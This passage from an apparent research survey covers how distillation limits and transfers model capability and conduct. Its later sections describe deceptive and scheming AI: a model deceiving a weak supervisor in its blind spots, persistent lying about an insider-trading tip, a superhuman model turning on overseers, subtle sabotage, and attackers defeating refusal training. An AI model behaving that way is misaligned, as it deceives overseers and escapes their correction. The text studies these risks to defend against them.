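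*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) combined the shift with ordinary distillation and reported consistent gains on mathematics, science and coding, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On longer tasks, however, the shift can fail completely. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) tried a similar reward on tasks where a model takes many actions in turn, using the shift wherever its sign agreed with the ordinary distillation signal. After 20 updates, accuracy on both test sets was zero, and on one of them all 800 attempts ran to the length limit without producing a complete tool call. The paper then returned to the ordinary distillation reward and used the shift only to choose which positions to train on.

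*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the reliability of a teacher's scores must be checked on text the student writes. Training changes that text, so a shift that is a good guide at the start can become a bad one later. Inspecting the two checkpoints does not show when this happens.

Hou and colleagues' own method is more selective. It rewards tokens that a strong model favours and a weak model doesn't, and penalises tokens with the reverse pattern. They based it on an experiment in which the two models briefly took over from the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, while it was solving problems. At positions where the student's probability for a token lay between those of the strong and weak models, one of the two wrote the next four tokens. The student's accuracy generally rose with more takeovers by the strong model and fell with more by the weak one.

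With JustRL-1.5B as the strong model, the trained student solved 77.5 percent of 173 competition problems within sixteen attempts, compared with 75.7 percent for JustRL-1.5B, a difference of three problems. The weak model solved only 39.9 percent, so it was not worth imitating, but it still helped. However, the researchers trained only on problems that the strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts and the weak model had never solved. Selecting those problems required an answer key, so this student also had help from checked answers.

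### Two weaker models and no verifier

One experiment in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* used no verifier and no new reinforcement learning. The better small model was Qwen3-4B and the worse one was Qwen3-0.6B, both as their developer released them. They averaged 14.9 and 1.7 percent on the four competitions. The student, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, rose from 17.0 to 23.0 percent on the competitions and from 57.6 to 58.8 on coding.

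This is evidence against a broad version of the teacher ceiling. Token scores from two weaker models improved a stronger student, which ended up better than both. The narrower claim still holds because the student trained to match the proxy teacher, which includes the student's own logits, rather than either small model. A perfect match would only bring the student to the proxy's level.

The proxy can be better than all three models because someone chose which small model's scores to add and which to subtract. Swapping them would push the student toward the mistakes of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The choice provides a single piece of information for the whole run, and here the models' sizes were enough to make it. The method also assumes that whatever makes the 4-billion-parameter model better than the smaller one would also make the student better.

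Suppose the smaller of the two weak models gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the larger gives it 0.5. The odds rise by a factor of 4, and applying that factor to the student's odds raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.86. If the token is instead a common misconception that the larger model has picked up and the smaller hasn't, the same calculation makes the student more confident in the misconception. The method works on average only if models gain more correct habits than wrong ones on the tasks in question as they grow, which is plausible for competition mathematics but not guaranteed for every subject.

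Verified answers may also have influenced the small models before the experiment began. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.6 percent on AIME 2024. Yang and colleagues report 21.5 percent for Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, so the model was probably the finished assistant rather than the raw pretrained model. Qwen's developers trained their smaller assistants by distillation from larger models that had been through reinforcement learning. The contrast between the two small models may therefore reflect how much each had learned from that training, as well as their sizes.

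It is also unclear whether the student gained new ability or made better use of what it had. The strongest evidence for the second explanation is that Qwen3-8B could already solve far more problems than the student did after training. It scored 75.0 percent on AIME 2024 when Fang and colleagues used it as a teacher, presumably with its reasoning mode on. The student in this experiment, the same model with reasoning off, improved from 26.1 to 33.1 percent. Even the contrast with a reinforcement-trained model raised it only to 68.9 percent.

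The tokens that the contrast favoured fit this explanation. The researchers took the 1 percent of tokens whose probability rose most from the smaller model to the larger and sorted them by their role in the solution. Analysis made up 44 percent of these tokens, compared with 33 percent of all tokens, while calculation made up 28 percent, compared with 41 percent of all tokens. The contrast mostly strengthened ways of approaching a problem, which a model of this size would probably have learned already.

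Theory gives some support as well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, reinforcement learning removes some of a model's original strategies and keeps the rest in the same relative proportions. A policy shift likewise only multiplies the student's existing probabilities, so it can't introduce a strategy whose probability is zero.

But small changes in probability can make a large difference over a whole answer. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the student gives each right step a probability of 0.1. The student would write the full solution about once in ten billion attempts. If the odds at each step rise by a factor of 4, that becomes about once in 130,000. This can bring a solution within reach that was out of reach in practice, so the word "elicited" is a poor guide to how useful the change is.

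Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the original student a thousand attempts at each problem and checking whether it ever solves the ones that the trained student solves. They could also repeat the experiment with reasoning switched on, where less unused ability remains. The experiment includes neither test. It also doesn't compare the method with sharpening the student's own answers, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did without a second model or an answer key. Nearly half of the total gain came from one of the four competitions, where the student's score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. The result shows that a contrast between weaker models can help a student performing below its ability, but it is still unknown whether it can help one already performing near its best.

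## Raising the teacher above the student before distilling

Imitation can keep improving a model if something improves the teacher before each round of training. A developer can give a copy of the student tools, more time, other copies to work with, or help from a person, then train the student to do alone what the copy did with that help. In every round, the assisted copy's level is still the ceiling that the student approaches, so the next round improves the student only if the help still raises its performance.

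### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this cycle for training AI systems on work that people can neither do nor judge. In announcing early experiments at OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei describe it as a way for people to supervise such work indirectly. Each round has two steps:

1. In amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of the current model, and combining their answers.
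2. In distillation, a new model trains to give the combined answers directly. Copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

CeSIA's AI safety textbook gives an example from medical research. One model finds the relevant studies, another extracts and summarises their findings, and a team of experts uses the summaries to decide on treatments. With the models' help, the experts can handle questions they could not handle alone.

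Suppose a model solves 40 percent of problems unaided and 70 percent when it can see a tool's output. If a round of distillation closes 80 percent of the gap, the unaided rate rises to 64 percent (40 + 0.8 × 30). The table compares two kinds of tool over repeated rounds. One never lifts the model above 70 percent, while the other always lets it solve half of the problems it would otherwise fail. In the first round, both raise the model to 70 percent.

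| Round | First tool: rate with tool → unaided rate after training | Second tool: rate with tool → unaided rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 → 64 | 70 → 64 |
| 2 | 70 → 68.8 | 82 → 78.4 |
| 3 | 70 → 69.8 | 89.2 → 87.0 |

Distillation works equally well in both columns, so the whole difference comes from amplification. Some kinds of help can't be distilled. A model that reads today's temperature from a weather service can't learn to give tomorrow's without the service.

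The ceiling is part of the appeal for safety, because an amplified overseer has some chance of supervising a student that ends up no better than the overseer. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* describes the aim as using each aligned AI to build one that is slightly smarter and still aligned. The proposal needs amplification to add ability faster than it adds mistakes, and critics doubt that any single design would manage this. In a critique published by MIRI, a research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he knew of no concrete setup in which all parts of the scheme worked together. He thought Christiano's answers to one difficulty tended to make others worse.

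### One model as both teacher and student

Three papers from January 2026 describe a simpler kind of amplification, self-distillation with extra information. The teacher is a copy of the model that reads something the student can't see, such as a worked solution, and scores each token the student writes. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, where both models read the same input and the teacher is stronger. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the target at each position is still the informed teacher's distribution.

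*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ceiling with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was taught about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Without help, the model answered none of the questions correctly. With the right Wikipedia article in view, it answered 91 percent fully correctly. After distillation, the student answered 89 percent without the article, compared with 80 percent after ordinary imitation of written answers. Since the model started at zero, the new knowledge must have come from the articles.

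A teacher's score with help can overstate how much it can teach a student. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the same model solved 42 percent of cases unaided and 100 percent with a demonstration in view, but the demonstration was an expert's response to the same request. Shenfeld and colleagues read fifty of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid, which suggests that it understood the demonstrations. However, a student answering a new request has no demonstration to follow.

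Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used feedback as the extra information. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote programs, and the teacher received error messages, failed tests and, when available, a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. The model solved 27.9 percent of the problems before training, 41.2 percent after reinforcement learning on outcomes, and 48.8 percent after self-distillation. Training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, though evaluation added hidden tests, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems.

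In a comparison of different kinds of feedback, the teacher solved 42.5 percent before training and the student ended at 48.3 percent. The student passed its original teacher because the teacher had improved too, as the researchers slowly updated its weights toward the student's. Students also reached 48.8 percent with a teacher whose weights never changed, probably because the information it received kept improving. Each new correct program gave the teacher another solution, and each failure gave it another error message.

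Tests on single hard problems show the same process more clearly. On 78 percent of these problems, the initial teacher never produced a correct program, even with feedback. Yet repeated rounds of attempt, feedback and distillation solved many of them. On the nine hardest, the method found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts by the original model. A teacher's scores can therefore help before the teacher can solve the problem, as long as the model keeps getting outside feedback on what went wrong.

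The third paper, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gave the teacher a worked solution to each mathematics problem and kept the teacher's weights fixed. After 100 training steps, the average score on three competitions rose from 37.1 to 42.5 percent for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, from 61.2 to 61.4 for one with 4 billion, and from 61.8 to 63.4 for one with 8 billion. Reinforcement learning reached at most 37.7, 62.7 and 64.0 for the same students. Self-distillation used much less compute, since the student wrote one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight of up to 16,000.

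### How much the extra information adds

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists several sources of the extra information: feedback, the model's own earlier reasoning, instructions such as a request to be concise, and solutions chosen by majority vote. The source determines who is really supervising. The worked solutions in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* came from a more powerful language model. Hübotter and colleagues' feedback came from running the student's programs, but when *MulFeRL* (2026) reran their method as a baseline, GPT-4o wrote the feedback. Majority voting involves no outside supervisor.

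In mathematics, the worked solution often accounts for much less of the gain than it seems to. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered with its long-reasoning mode off. The table gives its average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher's reasoning mode | What the teacher read besides the problem | Student's score (%) |
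|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 |
| Off | The correct solution | 59.5 |
| Off | The solution to a different problem | 67.6 |
| On | The correct solution | 59.4 |
| On | Nothing | 60.3 |

Giving the teacher a solution to the wrong problem worked better than giving it the correct solution, and a teacher with reasoning switched on needed no solution. The best student scored 71.9 on AIME 2024, while Zhao, Xie and colleagues report 75.8 for the untrained model with reasoning on. So the students were probably recovering a way of working that the model already had.

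Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the three competitions from *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The average gain was 4.1 points when the teacher had no solution, 4.1 when it had the answer to another problem, 4.9 when it had a polished solution, and 2.3 when it had a complete record of the reasoning. On problems like those in training, the gain was 1.3 points larger with a polished solution than with none, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A complete record did help SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, by 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version of that model had fallen below its starting score.

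These controls don't apply to the disaster questions, where the model had no hidden knowledge to recover, and neither study tested feedback from running programs. But a developer who sees a student improve under an informed teacher can't assume that the information caused the improvement. Running the same training without the information, or with information about a different problem, would show how much the information added.

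### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

A teacher that is given the solution has no need to express doubt as it reasons, and its student can learn to express less doubt too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the solution changed R1-Distill-7B's answers to 100 mathematics problems that it sometimes solved. Without the solution, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe", and 30 percent were correct. Given the full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 expressions of doubt, and 98 percent were correct.

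The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 after training on answers written without help, and to 20.2 after training on the confident answers. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that all five of its models scored lower after training on correct reasoning without expressions of doubt, and the largest fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent.

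On-policy self-distillation caused the same kind of damage. When the teacher could see full solutions, R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 percent, whereas reinforcement learning slightly raised it. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for words of doubt to ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance fell again, though by less. The student can copy the teacher's confidence but not its knowledge of the answer, so on an unfamiliar problem it commits to its first approach without checking it.

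Showing the teacher the student's original attempt can also reduce exploration. When Hübotter and colleagues included the attempt along with the feedback, the teacher's new programs produced the same output as that attempt 30 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. The trained student's choices became less varied, and it solved 44.5 percent of the problems instead of 48.3 percent.

Hübotter and colleagues also found that their students wrote much shorter answers, but accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. The chemistry questions fell into six types, and the programming set had 131 problems that the student saw repeatedly. The mathematics set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests used problems outside that set. On a narrow range of tasks, a student can learn which approach works and rarely needs to reconsider.

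Self-distillation also depends on a capable teacher. According to the project page for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a model that can't understand a solution gives no useful scores after reading it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model.

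### Training the teacher hard, then distilling cautiously

Another way to raise the teacher is to change its weights. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (ERPD), Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 1,000 mathematics problems sixteen times each and checked the final answers. They then made the teacher by training a copy of the model on this fixed set of attempts for dozens of steps, far more than the usual handful. Heavy training on old attempts improves a model at first, but also changes it in ways unrelated to mathematics. They therefore distilled the teacher into the original model for only ten steps and limited how far each token's probability could move.

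The table gives average scores on three competitions, one of which the researchers also used to choose their settings.

| Round | Student before | Teacher | Teacher's lead | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 5.9 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 4.5 | 73.6 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 3.6 | 76.4 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 1.1 | – |

The student did not match its teacher in any of the first three rounds, and each gain depended on a new batch of checked answers. As the teacher's lead shrank, the student had less room to improve. In preliminary tests, distilling the fourth teacher in the same way brought no further improvement. Chen and colleagues then switched to distilling a policy shift, the difference between the fourth teacher and the much weaker student from round 1, and the student reached 79.3.

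Distillation also helped because the student didn't take on all of the teacher's changes. The first student moved only a quarter as far from the original model as its teacher did, measured by KL divergence, but its score rose more than half as much. When the researchers skipped distillation and trained the teacher on a second batch, its score rose only from 73.8 to 74.0, and the score of a more lightly trained teacher fell from 70.6 to 68.4.

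In a comparison on a single competition, the teacher scored 61.0, and a student trained to match it plateaued at 61.2. A student trained instead to follow the fixed difference between the teacher and the original model reached 65.1. Another teacher, trained on the same attempts with a weaker penalty, scored 67.6, so the 65.1 was still within what could be learned from the data. The student of this stronger teacher didn't surpass it.

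### Where generalization takes over from oversight

Amplification works only where the assisted overseer can judge the result. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggests using scalable oversight wherever people can supervise an AI system's behaviour, if necessary with AI assistants that other assistants have helped to check. He suggests using weak-to-strong generalization elsewhere, such as on tasks that are no easier to judge than to do, where supervision data are very scarce, or where the situations the system is used in differ from its training.

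Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization can also work together on one task. People could judge answers with AI assistance, then train a strong model on those judgments to judge new answers. Or an overseer could split a task until it can't be split further, then rely on generalization to supervise the pieces. Leike roughly guesses that the systems he hopes to align are within four orders of magnitude of human level, measured in effective training compute. He expects to cover about one of those orders with simple weak-to-strong training, one or two because judging is easier than doing, and the rest with scalable oversight or other techniques.

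Leike is wary of relying on generalization where nobody can check the result, and calls this a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when people were taking this leap, so that would be a natural time for it to turn on them. He prefers to use one approach to test the other, for example by training a model with scalable oversight and having a separately trained weak-to-strong judge evaluate it. A model that passed many such checks would be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and a liar would have to be more capable to pass each added check.

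Weak-to-strong gains come from the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor. Training the student to match a teacher's token probabilities tries to remove that disagreement, so a developer who trains this way has to get all the improvement from amplifying the teacher before distillation.

### When an amplified teacher's scores count as oversight

An amplified teacher's scores can make a student more capable without usefully supervising it. For the scores to count as oversight, the help given to the teacher must include information about whether the work is acceptable, and at least some of it must come from outside the model. A copy of the student that reads a worked solution still has the student's habits, so if the student tends to hide mistakes, the copy may assign high probability to text that hides them. The help must also concern the property people care about. Test results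 can teach a student to write programs that pass, but they don't reveal a security hole that no test covers.

The teacher's advantage has to hold on the text the student writes. Zhang and colleagues compared the teacher's average token rewards for right and wrong answers to the same problem. When the teacher had read the complete reasoning, right answers scored higher if the student had answered directly, but wrong answers scored higher if it had reasoned at length. The weights and the reference were the same in both cases. Training on the long answers turned gains into declines in both model families, but this also changed how much of each response the training loss covered.

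Finally, the student must be able to apply what it learns without the help the teacher had, or it may learn only the overconfidence that Kim and colleagues measured. Checking the student's finished answers separately would catch some of these failures. *VASPO* (2026) treats a verifier's reward and an informed teacher's scores as complementary signals. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* has no such check because its students usually stop before reaching a final answer.

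### How errors pass from round to round

Within a round of amplification, small errors compound. If an overseer splits a question into 20 parts and needs every part to be right, assistants that get each part right 99 percent of the time produce a correct overall answer only 82 percent of the time. Distillation then trains the next model on the wrong answers along with the right ones.

Across rounds, the outcome depends on how many inherited flaws the overseer removes. Let $b_k$ be the share of flawed answers after round $k$, $c$ the fraction of inherited flaws that the overseer catches and corrects, and $n$ the share of new flaws that each round adds. Then

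$$b_{k+1} = (1-c)\,b_k + n.$$

If each round adds 1 percentage point ($n = 1$) and the overseer catches half ($c = 0.5$), the flawed share levels off at $n/c$, or 2 percent. If it catches none, the share reaches 10 percent after ten rounds. An overseer that relies on copies of the flawed model may also get worse at catching flaws, in which case the share need not level off.

Experiments have produced small versions of this. Student models trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts included no such text. The researchers mostly removed these phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. This worked because they had noticed the phrases and because the phrases appeared in a predictable place.

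Loss of doubt is harder to spot and can compound. When Kim and colleagues moved the teacher's weights 5 percent of the way toward the student's at each step, answers shortened faster and scores fell further than with a fixed teacher, because each more confident student produced a more confident teacher. Hübotter and colleagues got their best results with teachers that also moved, but by 1 percent per step, on a narrower set of problems and with new test results after every attempt. On the chemistry questions, accuracy rose while expressions of doubt disappeared, so a developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have passed the loss of doubt on to the next teacher.

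## What the limit means for plans that start from a trusted weak model

In one experiment, a small model trained to be honest made a much larger one more honest by scoring its tokens, with little loss of ability. This is encouraging for plans that start from a trusted weak model, meaning one that developers judge unlikely to be dangerous, usually because its abilities are limited. But the experiment involved lies that a small model can recognise. On work the small model can't judge, the larger model either matches it and wastes its own extra ability, or departs from it and gives answers for which the small model's good record is no evidence.

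### Four plans that share a name

Safety researchers use the word "distillation" for at least four plans, which differ in who teaches whom.

| Plan | Teacher | Student | What should carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy conduct upward | A trusted weak model | A stronger model | Honesty, refusal of harmful requests and other good conduct |
| Train a chain of successors | Each model in turn | The next, slightly stronger model | The first model's good conduct |
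| Copy skills downward | A strong model that developers doubt | A weaker model that they trust | Skills, without the strong model's bad traits |
| Imitate, then reinforce | People or a trusted model, followed by a reward for results | A model with more ability than it shows | Conduct from the imitation, skill from the reward |

A developer may trust a model because it behaves well or because it is too weak to do harm. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, call a model trusted if they are confident that it isn't hiding bad intentions from tests, typically because it couldn't do so successfully. Trust based on weakness can't pass to a stronger student. A small model may never have hidden a flaw in a large program only because it didn't know how, so its record is little evidence about a student that does know how.

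### Conformity and departure

Suppose the student and the teacher each always give the same answer to a given question, and their answers differ on a share $\delta$ of questions. On all other questions, both are right or both are wrong. Call the share of questions that only the student gets right its gains, and the share that only the teacher gets right its losses. Then

$$\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy} = \text{gains} - \text{losses} \le \delta.$$

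If the teacher gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the student answers 100 of them differently, the student can get at most 700 right. It will usually get fewer, because some of its different answers will be wrong. If 60 of the 100 correct the teacher, 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one, and 25 replace one wrong answer with another, the student gets 645 right. A developer who accepts only what the teacher would have written has to reject the 60 corrections along with the 15 new mistakes.

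The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers. If the teacher answers 0.1 percent of questions harmfully, a student that differs from it on 10 percent of questions could answer as many as 10.1 percent harmfully. To guarantee a rate below 0.2 percent from the teacher's record alone, the developer would have to make sure the student differs on less than 0.1 percent of questions, and the student could then gain at most 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. The misfit between a student and its weak teacher can explain an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the answers that differ from the teacher's are safe.

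The best defense of these plans is that not every departure from the teacher matters for safety. Norms such as honesty may require less ability than the tasks they govern. A model doesn't have to be good at trading shares to classify lying about the reason for a trade as wrong. A weak teacher could then supervise the student's conduct while another signal, such as a verifier, improves its skill, so that the student departs from the teacher only in how it does the work.

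This works only for norms that the teacher can apply. Applying a rule against leaving security holes in a program takes as much skill as finding the holes. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler example of a teacher that has never heard of methamphetamine. That teacher can't recognise a harmful request about the drug, even if it would refuse every request about drugs it knows.

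### A small honest teacher for larger models

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reply with on-policy distillation. Their models managed a simulated share portfolio and received a private tip about a coming merger. Each model had to decide whether to trade, explain its decision to a manager, and then say, when asked directly, whether it had known of the merger. The researchers counted a run as persistent deception if the model traded on the tip, concealed this in its report, and then denied knowing of the merger. In some runs, a team of three models shared the work.

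The teachers were smaller models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on general honesty examples, none of which involved insider trading. The students included models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Each student was first fine-tuned on the same honesty examples. It then answered a separate set of honesty prompts while the frozen teacher scored its tokens by reverse KL. The table gives the share of all runs with persistent deception.

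| | One model | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After honesty fine-tuning | 16% | 30% |
| After distillation from the small teacher | 6% | 15% |

These are averages over seven students, three of which had a teacher of their own size. The four larger students also improved at the distillation stage, both alone and in teams. On three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the largest loss for any student was 3.2 points. The students probably kept their abilities because the distillation used only honesty prompts, and matching a small model on those prompts doesn't require matching its mathematics.

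The teacher's scores may not account for all of the improvement. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) distinguishes training a strong model only on a trustworthy weak model's labels from training it on those labels and also training it directly for trustworthiness. Onyame and colleagues did both, and their main results don't include a student that only received more honesty fine-tuning. The benefit also varied. In one condition with a high risk of detection, teams of 8-billion-parameter models traded on the tip more often after distillation (20 percent of runs) than after fine-tuning (15 percent).

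Still, this is the most direct evidence that a weaker model's token scores can improve a stronger model's behavior. The dilemma barely applies in this case, because even a small model can recognize that denying the tip is a lie. The experiment doesn't test a student that deceives in ways its teacher can't understand.

### Safety training from a better prompt

Two other methods from 2026 correct behavior by self-distillation, in which the teacher is given a different prompt than the student. They show how much behavior can change without much loss of skill, but not whether a weaker supervisor could cause that change.

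In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher one instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful requests and another that encouraged it to help with harmless ones. The student saw neither instruction. For Qwen3-8B, the average share of harmful responses on three tests fell from 27.3 to 1.9 percent, and the average reasoning score rose from 84.0 to 86.6. Across five models, the method did better on both safety and reasoning than fine-tuning on safe answers written by the same model.

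Most of the correction came early in the answer. On harmful requests, the teacher and the untrained model disagreed most in the first ten tokens, especially on words that begin compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here", and the disagreement faded after about thirty tokens. If a few tokens decide whether a model refuses, a supervisor could correct those and leave the rest of the answer to the student. In these experiments that happened automatically, because the teacher and student were the same model and mostly agreed elsewhere. A weaker teacher would also disagree with its student about facts and reasoning, and the loss would pull the student toward the teacher on those tokens too.

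Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. The student might read a multiple-choice question along with a user's claim that a wrong option is correct, while the teacher read only the question. Across three models, distillation cut the rate at which students adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 11.2 percent. The researchers also trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests, using a teacher that saw each request without its disguise. They then trained a separate attacker against each finished model. The attackers succeeded on 12 and 4 percent of test requests against two fine-tuned Qwen3 models, and on 0 and 1 percent against the distilled versions.

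The teacher ceiling applies to conduct as well as skill. Han and colleagues note that their training signal is limited by what the teacher does with the better prompt, and their method adds no new knowledge. Fu and colleagues similarly compared three instructions on each of three models and found that the more often an instruction turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones, the safer the student became. Their students also remained vulnerable to attackers that revise a request after each failure. One such attack succeeded on Qwen3-8B 12.8 percent of the time after distillation and 8.6 percent after fine-tuning.

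### Which habits a student picks up

Some of a teacher's habits pass to its student faster than others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their answers. The students almost never made this mistake before training. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05.

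The likely cause is that reverse KL pushes only weakly on tokens the student rarely writes. If the teacher makes the mistake 20 percent of the time and the student 0.07 percent, forward KL's initial push is about fifty times stronger than reverse KL's. To test this, the researchers increased reverse KL's push to match forward KL's at the point where the list could end early. With only that change, the students learned the mistake.

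Reverse KL delays such errors but does not reliably block them. With five times as much training, one Qwen3 student learned to make the mistake about as often as the teacher in three of eight runs. A student that already made it in 0.11 percent of its answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. A student can also pick up a rare mistake while learning a more common habit from the teacher. Distillation corrected one student that often continued its lists past the end, but also taught it to stop early in 9 percent of answers. A teacher without the flaw corrected the same student without this side effect.

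The delay may be a problem for a developer who wants to copy good conduct. A student that never admits mistakes will rarely write the first words of an admission, so reverse KL gives it little push to start admitting them. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested only errors and leave open whether rare good behaviour is delayed too, but nothing in the loss distinguishes good habits from bad ones. The successful safety methods may have worked partly because they avoided this problem. The students in *When Agents Collude* had already learned some honest answers through fine-tuning, and Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

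A developer could also miss an inherited bad habit by testing a distilled model only when it always gives its most probable token. The Qwen3 students' lists looked almost perfect under this test, even though the students made the teacher's mistake at its usual rate when they sampled.

### Good behaviour only where the teacher can tell

Yang, Shen and colleagues tested what happens when a strong student has a goal that conflicts with its weak teacher's supervision. The teacher labelled which of two answers was more harmless, and the strong student trained on those labels. In some runs the student also trained on examples that rewarded helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. In others it received a direct reward for preferring harmful answers. The models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with further tests on Llama 3.

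The conflicting goal made students wrong on some questions that they would otherwise have got right. The researchers' "deception score" is the share of these new errors that fell on questions the weak model could not answer confidently but the strong model could after training on correct labels. In the first set of experiments, most scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap in ability widened, and they rose faster than the share of questions that only the strong model could answer.

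The researchers interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones, but the scores measure where errors occur, not intent. A simpler possible explanation is that the teacher's labels are close to even or often wrong where it is unsure, so they do little to counter the competing goal. This would also explain why training only on the teacher's correct and confident labels didn't help, since that leaves unfamiliar questions unsupervised. Under either explanation, the student behaves worst where the teacher is least able to notice.

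*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) separates two kinds of confident error in a strong student. In blind-spot deception, the student is confidently wrong where the weak teacher is uncertain. In an inherited error, the teacher is confidently wrong too. The dilemma is that a student that conforms more closely to the teacher inherits more of its errors, while one that departs more can make mistakes in the teacher's blind spots. Measuring only the agreement between student and teacher would not distinguish the two kinds of error.

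### Passing conduct along a chain

If a wide gap in ability causes the problem, a developer could train a series of models with smaller gaps between them. Yang, Shen and colleagues had the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained Mistral-7B. This consistently lowered the deception score, but a substantial part of the problem remained. The intermediate model could presumably judge some cases that the weak model couldn't.

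Using a chain of models, each teaching the next, doesn't extend what the first model's record can guarantee. Suppose ten successors raise accuracy from 60 to 90 percent in equal steps of 3 points. Each must differ from its teacher on at least 3 percent of questions, and the last must differ from the original model on at least 30 percent. If each differs from its teacher on 10 percent, and questions can have more than one correct answer, the last could differ from the original on every question. Trust therefore requires checks at each step, just as iterated distillation and amplification requires a new source of improvement in each round.

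Those checks need to cover more than the training text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that a student could inherit misaligned behaviour from data with no examples of it, which would make the problem harder to detect from one generation to the next.

### Copying skills from a model that developers doubt

The teacher ceiling does no harm when the teacher is the stronger model. A student that starts far behind can improve a great deal before it reaches the teacher's level, and a developer may be content if it never does. The danger is that the student will copy the teacher's unwanted traits along with its skills.

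In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Ryan Greenblatt describes a plan for a developer whose powerful model may be scheming, meaning it pursues its own goals while hiding them. The developer trains a weaker model, which isn't scheming, to imitate the powerful one. In a central case, the weaker model is the base model that the developer turned into the powerful one through reinforcement learning. This imitation training takes little compute, so the developer can try it many times.

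Greenblatt is hopeful mainly because the developer can choose what the student sees. A strong model may have learned its skills in environments where it often cheated, and cheating may have led to scheming. The developer can then have it demonstrate those skills on other tasks and remove any cheating from those demonstrations. The weaker model might learn to program from them without learning the tendencies the strong model picked up by cheating. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers some support, since it found that distillation discards abilities that a teacher still has but no longer shows, while preserving the behaviour the developer wants.

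Greenblatt also describes ways the plan could fail. Sabotage may be too subtle for any filter to catch. Harmless-looking text may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure. Or training may tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, whatever text it learns from.

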